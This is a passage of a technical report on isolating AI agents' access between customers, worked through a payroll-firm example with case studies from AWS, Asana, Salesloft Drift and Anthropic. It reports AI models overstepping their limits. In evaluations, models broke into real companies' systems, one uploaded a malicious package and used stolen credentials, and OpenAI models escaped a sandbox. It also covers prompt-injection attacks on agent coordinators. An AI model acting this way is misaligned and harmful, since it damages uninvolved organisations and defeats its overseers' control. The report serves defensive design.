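Amazon blames user error. In its published reply, it says a misconfigured role was the cause and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

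For partitioning, the permissions matter more than who was to blame. Kiro may have chosen badly, but it could carry out the choice only because someone's permissions were too broad, as Amazon says. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a colleague's approval, which AWS would normally require. An agent given an engineer's role also gets any mistakes in how that role was set up, and it may use permissions the engineer has never noticed.

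Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. A reviewer might well stop someone from deleting an environment, but review alone doesn't narrow the role's permissions. In its published reply, Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" but doesn't say whether they include narrower roles for agents.

Amazon says the event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It told The Decoder that the outage was in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS has said that credentials from its Beijing region work only there, but neither Amazon nor the press has reported that a boundary around China contained the agent. Kiro may have had access to a single environment, or it may have had access to many and deleted one. An operator would need to see the role the agent used, not just the size of the outage, to know what else the agent could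 have damaged.

Several Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident didn't affect a service customers use, and in its published reply called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

### Default roles that covered every agent in the account

At PocketOS and AWS, someone held more access than they realised. AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit, which sets up new agents, created such access automatically. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the toolkit. With one command, it creates a runtime, a memory store, a repository for the agent's packaged code and a role.

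A policy can name the exact resource that a role may use, or it can use a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any name. The toolkit's default role used wildcards. For memory, the permitted resource ended in `memory/*`, which covers every agent's memory in the account, when the new agent needed only its own. Unit 42 found similar wildcards in other parts of the role. Together they allowed an agent to:

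- read and change what other agents had stored in memory;
- download the packaged code of other agents and of unrelated programs;
- run code in any code interpreter in the account, including one with more powerful permissions than the agent's own;
- start any other agent.

These permissions undo much of the isolation AgentCore provides elsewhere. If the payroll firm used the toolkit to create 200 agents in one account, each session would still run in its own microVM, but an attacker who took over customer 17's agent could read or falsify the notes the other 199 had saved. Putting each customer's agent in a separate account would keep the same default role from reaching the other agents.

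Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025 and published its analysis in April 2026. The analysis describes what an attacker could do and names no victim. AWS didn't dispute it, but replied that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

AWS's position is reasonable for a test account with no customer data, where a wildcard role does little harm. But a prototype often becomes the production system, and nothing stops working when the role is too broad. Railway had the same problem with its tokens, where the easiest choice gave the most access. A toolkit that created a role limited to one agent's resources would protect better than a warning, because an engineer in a hurry would get the narrow role by default. Until a toolkit does this, the payroll firm should search its agents' policies for asterisks before it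 lets customers in.

### When a shared component fails

An agent can stay within its task and still receive another customer's data if the service it calls misidentifies the customer. Asana, which sells project-management software, launched an MCP server in early May 2025 so that AI products such as ChatGPT and Copilot could query its customers' projects. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that a bug in the server exposed data to other users for about a month.

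Asana found the bug on 4 June, according to Nudge Security, which helps firms track their online software. It estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected. The exposed data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files, but only within the permissions of the person using the MCP server. Asana took the server offline and fixed its code. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana informed customers on 16 June and that the server was back online the next day.

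It was unclear at the time whether anyone had seen another company's data, partly because Asana depended on its customers to find out. In its email, quoted by UpGuard, another security company, Asana asked them to check what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. It also told them to review information their AI tools had generated. Agents make this kind of clean-up harder, because one may already have put a misdirected record into a summary, an email or its own memory.

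The payroll firm would risk the same sort of bug if it put all 200 customers behind one tool server and relied on that server's code to separate them. A customer filter in the database should catch such a mistake.

#### Hundreds of customers' tokens in one place

The Drift thefts of August 2025 began with a shared store of credentials. Drift is an AI chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to their systems, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application act in another without the user's password. Each token opened only one customer's systems, so the customers appeared well separated.

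Drift kept its customers' tokens in its own AWS environment. According to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's AWS environment, where they obtained the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in Google's report on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems between about 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might open more systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the thefts affected more than 700 organisations.

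*The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), an analysis by the security company SpecterOps, explains that each company that enabled Drift created a path from Salesloft's cloud to its own Salesforce data, which connected otherwise separate customers. Most customers probably saw only an approved application. SpecterOps also argues that Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so an attacker with access to GitHub could also get into AWS. When CyberScoop reported on Salesloft's statement, the company hadn't explained how the attackers got from GitHub to AWS, or why it stored customers' access tokens in AWS.

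Some limits did hold:

- **The caller's address.** Attackers tried a stolen token on Okta, a company that sells login software, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* credits a rule that accepted connections to its Salesforce system only from approved internet addresses.
- **The resource each token covered.** Tokens for Drift's email feature opened only the individual accounts that a company had connected. As Larsen and colleagues explain, the attackers couldn't use them to reach the company's other Google accounts. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed email account and no effect on its Salesforce system.
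- **The separation between products.** Salesloft says that Mandiant, the security firm it hired, verified the technical separation between Drift and its main product and found no evidence of compromise in the main product's production systems.

IP address restrictions would have stopped many of these thefts, but few companies use them. CyberScoop reports that setting them up is manual and often laborious, since every vendor involved has to supply its addresses and use only those. Okta says it requires the same controls of all its critical suppliers, and that these controls protected it again when attackers compromised another vendor, Gainsight, later in 2025.

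No agent misbehaved in the Drift case, but the payroll firm should study it because its credential proxy would be a similar store, with 200 customers' credentials in one place. The firm could encrypt each customer's credentials with a separate key and ask banks and tax offices to accept them only from the proxy's address. Stolen credentials would then not work from any other address, though someone who controlled the proxy could still use them. A hosting company can also be such a store. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) discloses that an attacker decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces in October 2026.

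### Test agents on an open network

An agent can leave its cell without a credential if the network is open. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises should run on a sealed network, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three occasions when the network was open and models got into real organisations' systems.

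Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises, the models had internet access even though their prompts said they didn't. Neither company knew. Anthropic checked only after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that had led to break-ins. The two victims it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the break-ins.

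Different things stopped the models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It gained access to several hundred rows of production data over four runs and identified the company as real each time, but did not stop for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then the model had collected and used one company's credentials. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as part of a cloud account unconnected with the exercise.

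In its September follow-up, Anthropic says that last result may have been lucky. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same run, it continued the attack most of the time.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. For example, when Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, the model judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the run it had clearly recognised this in only about 1% of its actions.

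Opus 4.7's reasoning is the most relevant to partitioning. It assumed that the real company was part of the exercise partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. The open connection therefore made the attack possible and also made it seem allowed. People who design boundaries tend to think about the first effect, what an agent could do if it went wrong, rather than the second. A payroll agent that found it could open customer 18's records might similarly conclude that they were part of its job.

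Anthropic also tested whether a written boundary would have worked. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it read, 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier, and never without the message. A payroll agent may take dozens of steps on one ticket, so an instruction at the start could lose much of its effect before the agent reaches the step where it matters. However, these replays began in the middle of an attack, and an instruction might work better on an agent that hasn't yet done anything wrong.

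Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the network is closed before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under supervision. It also wants prompts to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than make claims that may be false, such as "You do not have internet access". A new monitor blocks attempts to leave the environment as they happen.

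### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the people in charge were wrong about where the boundary was. Crane thought his token only managed domains. Amazon found that an employee's permissions were broader than expected, and Anthropic believed its test network was closed. Many of Drift's customers probably didn't know that access to their Salesforce data depended on Salesloft's cloud. None of these errors caused trouble in ordinary use, so nobody had a reason to look for them.

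Narrower credentials would help in only some of these cases. Limiting the token to domains would probably have prevented the damage at PocketOS, and narrower default roles would remove the weakness in AgentCore. By Amazon's account, a narrower credential would also have prevented the Cost Explorer outage. It would have done little in the other three cases, because Asana's bug was in the code that was supposed to enforce the boundary, Drift's tokens were already separate when the attackers stole them together, and Anthropic's models left through the network.

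When something limited the damage, it usually belonged to a different system from the one that failed. Okta's address rule ran in its Salesforce system, outside Drift. PyPI removed the malicious package without Anthropic's help, and Railway recovered data that PocketOS could no longer see. Written rules were less effective. The PocketOS agent broke its rules, and Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had identified as real. Azure SRE Agent's early failures had already led Microsoft to move its controls out of the agent's reach.

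In all six cases, the agent found a token, a role or a connection that already let it through, so the cases don't prove that a well-built boundary will hold. But the OpenAI models that prompted Anthropic's review used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment, and they reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closing the obvious gaps is still the best place to start, but an operator whose agents are good at hacking can't assume that a correctly configured sandbox is enough.

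### Why the incidents can't give a rate

An insurer or a manager at the payroll firm would like to know how often an agent crosses a boundary. They can't work this out from publicised incidents, which provide neither a count of crossings nor a count of the agent runs in which one could have happened.

The number of known crossings depends on who discloses them. The public knows about the PocketOS incident because the company's founder wrote an angry post, and about the Kiro outage because employees spoke to a newspaper. Amazon says no customer asked about that outage, so it might have stayed private without those employees. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, but the first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which turned up in August in transcripts that search had overlooked.

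Public databases can't correct for this, because they draw on the same reports. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cost Explorer, *Incident 1442* (2026), gives an approximate date and lists five reports. One is Amazon's reply, and at least three of the other four rely on the same Financial Times article. A count of such entries would reflect press coverage as much as the number of accidents.

The number of runs is even harder to establish. Nobody publishes how many agents hold an account-wide token and never misuse it. Anthropic is an exception because it knows how many transcripts it searched, but the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Six harmful runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training runs unrelated to hacking. Seven harmful runs among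 those is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower for almost the same set of events. Neither rate applies to a payroll agent, because nobody has told it to break into anything.

Operators also rarely have a reason to publish cases where a boundary worked. If a database refuses a request for customer 18's records, the result is a line in a log. Okta wrote about its blocked attack because the same attack had harmed hundreds of other companies. To learn how much partitioning reduces harm, someone would have to compare operators that use it with similar operators that don't, and count the refused requests along with the successful ones. The payroll firm can at least do its own counting, by recording every request its boundaries refuse and how many tickets its agents handled in the same period.

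## How can an agent do work that spans several cells?

Some of the requests that the payroll firm's boundaries refuse will be legitimate work. Most tickets concern one employer, but at least four kinds of task do not:

- An engineer wants to know why pay runs are failing, and the cause may be in another cloud account.
- A fraud analyst wants to know whether one bank account receives wages from several employers.
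- A tax authority corrects a tax table, and the firm has to apply the correction for all 200 customers.
- The accountant who looks after customers 17, 18 and 19 wants to compare their overtime.

A strict partition hardly affects the tax correction, which consists of 200 similar, independent jobs. The accountant's comparison needs a few totals from each cell. Tracing a failure is harder, because nobody knows in advance which account the trace will lead to.

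No single cell can answer the fraud question, because the analyst wants every bank account that appears in at least two customers' payrolls. Suppose customers 17, 63 and 140 all pay wages into the same account. In each of the three cells, that account belongs to one ordinary-looking employee. An instance confined to customer 17 can read only the accounts in that customer's payroll, so it can't find the match.

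Operators have five main ways to do such work without going back to a master credential:

| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | What a compromised instance gains | What the task loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide reading, narrow writing | Anything the reading role covers | All of that data, but changes in one cell only | Repairs elsewhere need another agent or a person |
| One cell at a time, with a fresh instance for each | Instructions going in, a status code coming out | One cell | Any comparison between cells |
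| A coordinator that accepts only fixed-format results | Numbers and categories declared in advance | In a cell, that cell; as coordinator, the power to start jobs in many | Any detail nobody thought to declare |
| Temporary wider access | Whatever the grant covers, until it expires | Every cell in the grant | Time spent waiting for approval |
| A separate store of aggregated data | Selected fields, copied beforehand | The contents of the store | Recent changes, and fields nobody copied |

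### Reading widely and writing narrowly

An agent tracing a fault mostly needs to look at things. The operator can give it a role that reads in many accounts and, if it has to make repairs, another role that writes in only one. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments*, a guide on AWS's community site, illustrates why wide reading helps. A service belonging to one business unit can't reach a database belonging to another, and the agent investigates:

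1. It reads the settings in the service's account and finds that they allow the connection.
2. It reads the settings in the company's central networking account and finds that someone deleted the route to the database 15 minutes ago.
3. It reports the deletion as the cause.

An agent confined to the service's account would have stopped after the first step without finding a fault.

An Agent Space is the container that sets what AWS DevOps Agent can access. In AWS's patterns for dividing access among teams, an application team's space also gets read-only access to the shared accounts the application depends on. The team that runs shared databases or networks has its own space, which covers that infrastructure but not every application. If an investigation leads to another team's system, AWS recommends a written procedure for escalating it to a person on that team. For a central operations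 team responsible for hundreds of applications, AWS still recommends one space per application team. It warns that a single monitoring account would bias investigations toward that account's main application.

The AWS re:Post guide allows broader access. It gives a central platform team one space that can read every production account, and it adds the company's log archive to each business unit's space. The guide calls this "NOT a security concern" because the agent can only read. That may be true of network settings, but it is wrong for payroll, where reading the data is often the harm. Sharing the log archive also removes some of the separation between business units, because the archive holds activity records from every account. The guide notes that an agent can use it to trace activity in accounts it can't access directly. The guide also suggests exempting the agent's roles from a company's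 regional restrictions, which would remove that boundary for the agent.

A compromised agent with wide read access often has a way to send the data out. DevOps Agent can post updates to Slack and to tickets, and it can query outside tools. AWS advises customers to connect only read-only tools, because tools that can write increase the risk from prompt injection. This reduces the risk, but a read-only tool can still leak data, because a search query sends text to the server that answers it.

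At the payroll firm, the agent that investigates outages can have read access across cells, provided the logs contain no salaries. If it finds a fault in customer 17's cell, it should open a ticket for an engineer or for the agent instance in that cell. An accepted answer in AWS re:Post's *How DevOps Agent handle incident resolution across multiple AWS accounts* similarly recommends narrow roles and human approval for automated repairs.

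### Correcting a tax table for 200 customers

The tax correction can run cell by cell. An engineer prepares the new table and a check, such as a sample salary with the tax it should produce. Then:

1. A dispatcher, which is an ordinary program, starts an agent instance in customer 1's cell with a credential for that customer.
2. The instance installs the table, recalculates the affected payslips and runs the check.
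3. It returns one of three codes: done, nothing to change, or needs a person.
4. The dispatcher destroys the instance and starts a new one for the next customer.

Much of this doesn't need a language model. A script could install the table, and the agent could handle exceptions, such as an employee whose tax someone has already adjusted by hand. If each run took five minutes, 200 runs would take almost 17 hours in sequence, or 50 minutes if 20 ran at a time. The engineer would want to check the results for a few customers before letting the rest proceed.

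Using a fresh instance for each customer matters because a reused instance would carry its context from one customer to the next. A hidden instruction in customer 17's records could then affect what the agent did for customers 18 to 200, even if the firm changed the agent's credential each time. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how the position of an injected instruction affects an undefended agent. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the malicious text arrived with the first call, 15.38% with the second and 5.88% with the third. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but an early instruction also has more chances to work because the model rereads it at every later step.

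Each instance in this arrangement can damage only one cell. The dispatcher is more dangerous because it can start an instance in any cell and give it instructions.

### The warning from Kaseya

Managed service providers, which run computers and networks for other businesses, have had this problem for years. Many of them used Kaseya VSA, a program for managing clients' machines remotely. On 2 July 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in VSA servers that Kaseya's customers ran themselves. The attackers used those servers to install ransomware across the networks of the providers' clients, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Large-scale ransomware attack via managed service providers likely to have significant impact* (2021).

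Kaseya (2021) reported that the attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 customers and compromised 800 to 1,500 small businesses. On average, each breached customer exposed roughly 16 to 30 other businesses. Businesses served by the same customer shared an administrator, even though they had no access to one another's networks.

Kaseya emphasised that its customers managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 businesses in total, so the attack reached only a tiny share of them. Kaseya's quick warning to shut the servers down probably helped, as did the breached customers' use of separate servers. Each provider was in effect a cell, but a very large one from its clients' point of view.

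CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US cyber security agency, tells providers to separate customers' data and not to share access to client networks. It tells clients to keep providers' accounts out of administrator groups and restrict those accounts to the systems the provider manages. These measures limit what an attacker can do with a stolen account, but they do less against an attacker who controls a tool designed to install software for every client.

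The payroll firm's dispatcher is that kind of tool, so it shouldn't be able to create jobs of its own. An engineer could sign each approved job with a key stored on another system, and each cell could reject any job without a valid signature for that cell. An attacker who took over the dispatcher could then delay the tax correction or try to run it twice, but couldn't replace it with an instruction to export bank details.

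Microsoft's rules for companies that administer its cloud services for customers show how access to separate tenants can still be concentrated in one company. Under the older scheme, a partner company could hold the role of Global Administrator, with control over nearly everything, in a customer's tenant indefinitely, according to Microsoft's *Granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP) API overview*. Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)* explains that under the replacement, partners no longer get access to every customer's tenant by default, and each customer must explicitly grant the roles a partner needs.

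These grants last at most two years, but a partner can set most of them to renew for six months at a time without asking the customer again. Grants of the Global Administrator role can't renew automatically. Microsoft also says that partners who want all their staff to manage all customers can put everyone in one security group. If a partner with 200 separate grants did this, an attacker who stole any member's login could act at all 200 customers. Microsoft suggests separate groups for partners who want to isolate their customers, and the payroll firm should use them for its own support engineers.

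### A coordinator that accepts only fixed-format results

The accountant's comparison needs a coordinator, an agent or program that assigns work to instances in several cells and combines their results. If the coordinator reads the instances' reports as ordinary text, an instruction hidden in one customer's records can reach it and then spread to other cells. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes such an attack, in which one injected text compromises several agents under a coordinator and gets them to leak data together.

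The usual remedy is to restrict the form of the answers. The payroll firm could do it this way:

1. The accountant selects customers 17, 18 and 19 on the website, which starts a coordinator with a signed token for those three.
2. The coordinator picks a job from a fixed menu, such as monthly totals.
3. An ordinary program starts a fresh instance in each cell, with a credential for that customer only.
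4. Each instance reads its customer's records and fills in a form.
5. The program rejects any form with an extra field, a value of the wrong type or a number outside a plausible range.
6. The coordinator receives three sets of numbers and writes the comparison.

The form could be as simple as this:

```json
{
  "employees": "integer",
  "gross_pay": "number",
  "overtime_hours": "number",
  "main_cause": "illness | seasonal demand | vacancies | other"
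}
```

A database query could supply the first three values without any model. The last may require an agent to read managers' notes, where someone could hide an instruction. If such an instruction took over customer 18's instance, it could make the instance return false figures or the wrong cause, and the accountant's comparison would be wrong. But the instance couldn't use the form to tell the coordinator to export salaries. Because the form allows only four categories of explanation, the accountant would lose any explanation that didn't fit them.

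Wen and colleagues tested a related design. Their main agent declares which fields it wants before it calls a tool. A separate worker reads the tool's output and returns only a structured object, and the main agent never sees the original text. They used GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injected attacks, and compared several designs:

| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
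| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Isolated workers only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Other checks, without isolated workers | 62.49% | 8.62% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

Isolation alone stopped most attacks but lowered the share of tasks completed by about seven percentage points. The full system recovered that loss by adding one model that checks workers' riskier actions and another that removes suspected instructions before the worker tries again.

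The protection depends on how strictly software enforces the form. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry an attacker's words to the main agent. Their system accepts any valid object in JSON, a standard data format, so the declared fields guide the worker's output but are not enforced. The payroll firm's program should check every field. The experiment separated workers by tool call rather than by customer, so it provides evidence about whether instructions reach the main agent, but not about whether customers' records stay apart.

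### Rules that follow the data

Fixed formats limit what reaches the coordinator, and information-flow control then limits what the coordinator can do by attaching labels to data and checking them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES, in which a label can list who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result.

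For the accountant's comparison, suppose each customer's totals are open to that customer's payroll manager and to the accountant. Then

Readers(17 and 18 combined) = {manager 17, accountant} ∩ {manager 18, accountant} = {accountant}.

The software lets the coordinator send the comparison to the accountant but not to either manager, whatever the coordinator has read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses the same rule, which it calls "permitted flow".

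FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and can block important actions once untrusted data has influenced the agent. It allows exceptions by ranking types of answer by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among four categories at most two, while free text has no fixed limit. An operator might therefore let a coordinator act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but not on a paragraph. Because the limit applies to each answer, a compromised instance that answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions could pass on 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text, so the firm should also limit the number of questions.

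These rules stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. They also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With GPT-4o, the agents completed these shares of tasks when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
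| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed only about half the tasks in banking, the area closest to payroll. Some of these failures were intentional, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others occurred because the model confused the names FIDES substitutes for hidden data. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, did better, so some of these failures should disappear as models improve. Costa and colleagues left yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers out of these tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the figures don't show how well a coordinator limited to such answers would perform.

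More recent results suggest a smaller drop in completed tasks. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applied information-flow rules to an agent that works through a command line. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, the system's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on office-type tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. But it asked for approval less often per completed task, by a factor of 5.8 on the office-type tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench.

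Once a coordinator has read something secret, the software has to label everything it passes on as secret too, so the restriction spreads. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with five working agents and tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive. The share of calls that carried a secret label was about five percentage points higher when all messages went through a coordinator than when agents that needed to share data had direct links. The simulation used no language models, so it measures how labels spread, not how many real tasks would fail.

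Direct links would still be a bad choice for the payroll firm. Linking 200 cells to one another would take 19,900 connections, each a route between two customers, while a coordinator would need 200. Gregory and colleagues found that no layout removed the problem, and that systems need a controlled way to lower a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this declassification when it releases selected secret data, and endorsement when it lets an agent treat selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. The payroll form can do both if the firm decides beforehand that these four values may leave a cell and that the coordinator may use them.

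### How much authority does the coordinator have?

A coordinator with no customer credentials can still do harm by instructing instances that have them. Its reach is everything its permitted jobs can read or change in every cell where it may start them. A coordinator that can send any instruction to any of 200 instances has almost the same reach as one that holds the master credential.

The instances are unlikely to notice a bad plan. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a test set-up in which specialist agents saw only the coordinator's latest instruction, never the original task. Coordinators given a harmful goal broke it into narrow instructions and didn't pass the goal on. Likewise, an instance at the payroll firm that receives "List the bank details changed this month" can't tell whether the coordinator is preparing an audit or a theft. Keeping each instance's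 context small protects customers from one another, but it also removes information the instance would need to refuse a harmful instruction.

Information-flow rules don't fully solve this either. A rule that blocks actions influenced by untrusted data won't stop a coordinator that oversteps its task without having read such data. The firm therefore has to limit the coordinator with ordinary software. The fixed menu determines which jobs it can start, and the signed token determines where it can start them. In the accountant's case, the coordinator could request monthly totals from three customers and nothing else. The firm should also start a new coordinator for each task, so that labels and hidden instructions don't accumulate. Where the steps never change, as in the tax correction, a dispatcher with no language model is even safer.

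### Wider access for a limited time

Some tasks don't fit a menu. Suppose customer 17 buys customer 63, and the firm has to move 63's employees into 17's payroll. An instance has to read detailed records in one cell and write them in the other, and it will probably meet problems that nobody listed in advance. The firm could grant it access for this task alone:

1. An engineer writes a request that names the task, both customers, the permitted operations and a time limit of two hours.
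2. Both customers approve it.
3. The credential proxy allows a new instance to read customer 63's records and write customer 17's.
4. When the task ends or the two hours run out, the proxy withdraws the access and the firm destroys the instance.

A compromised instance could misuse both cells for up to two hours, but it couldn't touch the other 198.

AWS launched a service of this sort in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). It lets Amazon products and approved partner companies request temporary access to a customer's account, mainly to set up software. The customer sees the requested permissions and approves or rejects them. According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, the access ends automatically after at most 12 hours.

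A partner's request for temporary access may include a new role that keeps working after that access ends. The partner must attach a permission boundary, which caps what the role can do, but AWS's *Understanding permissions* states that all customers share the same boundary policy and nobody can adjust it for one of them. The payroll firm should therefore forbid its temporary credentials from creating roles, keys or scheduled jobs, since these could leave a permanent link between two customers after a two-hour grant.

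The arrangement also depends on people reading what they approve. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users accept about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests add up. Requests for access to a second customer should be rare enough that each one looks unusual.

An approval can also become invalid before the agent uses it. Say customer 63 cancels the transfer 20 minutes after approving it. The agent read the approval at the start, and its credential is valid for another hour and 40 minutes, so the database accepts its next write. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent took. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have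 cancelled it, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

Santos-Grueiro also tested a remedy on agents that fixed software bugs and then published the result. In 12 runs, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval for publishing to production without telling the agent. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged accepted all 12 publications. A service that rechecked the approval in the same step as the write accepted none, and in 11 of 12 such cases the agent went on to publish to a staging environment that it still had permission to use. The recheck added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, so the payroll firm could run one on every write with little delay. But a recheck can't undo a read. When customer 63 cancels, its employees' salaries may already be in the instance's context, so the firm should destroy the instance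 as soon as the approval lapses.

### Finding one bank account under several employers

A coordinator with short answers can't run the fraud search. Asking each instance "Is any bank account suspicious?" would produce 200 honest noes, because the account looks normal everywhere. Something about every account has to leave every cell. An agent with access to all 200 payrolls could do the search, but it would also see every salary. A separate store can hold much less:

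1. Each night, an ordinary program in each cell converts every employee's bank account number into a fingerprint, a long code calculated with a secret key. The same account produces the same fingerprint in every cell.
2. The program sends the fingerprints and the customer number to the store, without names or salaries.
3. A database query lists the fingerprints that appear under more than one customer.
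4. A fraud analyst looks at the matches and, where one seems suspicious, requests temporary access to the two or three cells involved.

The secret key matters because a British sort code and account number have only 14 digits between them. If the fingerprints were made without a key, someone who stole the store could calculate the fingerprint of every possible account and look up the matches. The key should stay with a separate service, where neither the agents nor the store's users can read it.

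An agent that helps the analyst needs access only to the store. Anyone who took over that agent would learn that customers 17, 63 and 140 pay the same account, but not whose account it is. An attacker inside customer 17's cell could add a fake employee with a known person's account number to find out whether another employer pays that person. This works only if the attacker sees the result, so matches should go to the fraud team and never back to the cells.

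The search has limits that wider access would not remove. It will flag an employee with two part-time jobs, as well as a couple with a joint account who work for different employers. It will miss a thief who uses a different account at each employer. The nightly copy also misses any account added and removed on the same day. The firm would also have to check that its contracts and data-protection law allow it to compare customers' data this way.

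Central stores are also common for monitoring. AWS's CloudWatch can collect measurements and logs from many accounts in one place, and its investigation feature can compare up to 25 accounts plus the central one, according to AWS re:Post. Such a store is safer than direct access only while its contents stay limited. If engineers keep adding fields that might be useful, it eventually holds a second copy of all 200 payrolls, which a single credential can open.

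### Do strict cells defeat the agent's purpose?

One objection to partitioning is that it removes what makes an agent useful. A script can handle a routine request at one customer, but an agent is more useful when it can follow a problem across cells or notice a pattern that no one person would see. The AWS re:Post guide opens with a similar claim that a production incident "rarely stays within one account". Strict isolation can also greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. When Wen and colleagues ran IsolateGPT, an earlier system that confines each application to its own sandbox, it blocked every attack but completed only 6.25% of tasks, against 63.54% for an undefended agent.

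Staff may also bypass a boundary that is too strict. If the payroll firm's engineers can't get an agent to compare two customers, someone with a deadline may give the agent their own login, which gives access to all 200. The five arrangements are partly a way to prevent this, because staff who have a reasonable way to work across the boundary have less reason to bypass it.

The usual reply is that most work stays in one cell if the cells match how the work divides. This doesn't contradict the claim about incidents, because the two claims concern different boundaries. A company's website depends on its database even when the two are in separate accounts, but one customer's payroll doesn't depend on another's. An investigation could therefore cross three accounts and still concern one customer.

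Nobody appears to have published the share of agent tasks that stay in one cell. AWS re:Post gives no figure for "rarely". Baig and colleagues found that most users of their hotel system had access to little, but this doesn't show how much access their tasks need. The IsolateGPT result comes from a benchmark of tool use, so it can't show how often a real firm's work crosses a boundary between customers.

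The payroll firm could measure what share of its own tasks involve a single customer by counting how many customers' records staff opened for each past ticket. If 4,900 of last year's 5,000 tickets involved a single customer, the share would be 98%. The count would miss questions that nobody asked because answering them by hand took too long, and it would include second customers whose records staff opened only for convenience. It would also weight all tasks equally, although one fraud search a month might save more money than hundreds of routine corrections. Even if the share were only 80%, the firm could handle those 4,000 tickets with single-customer credentials and build one of the other arrangements for the remaining 1,000.

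## How much harm does partitioning prevent when one cause can strike every cell?

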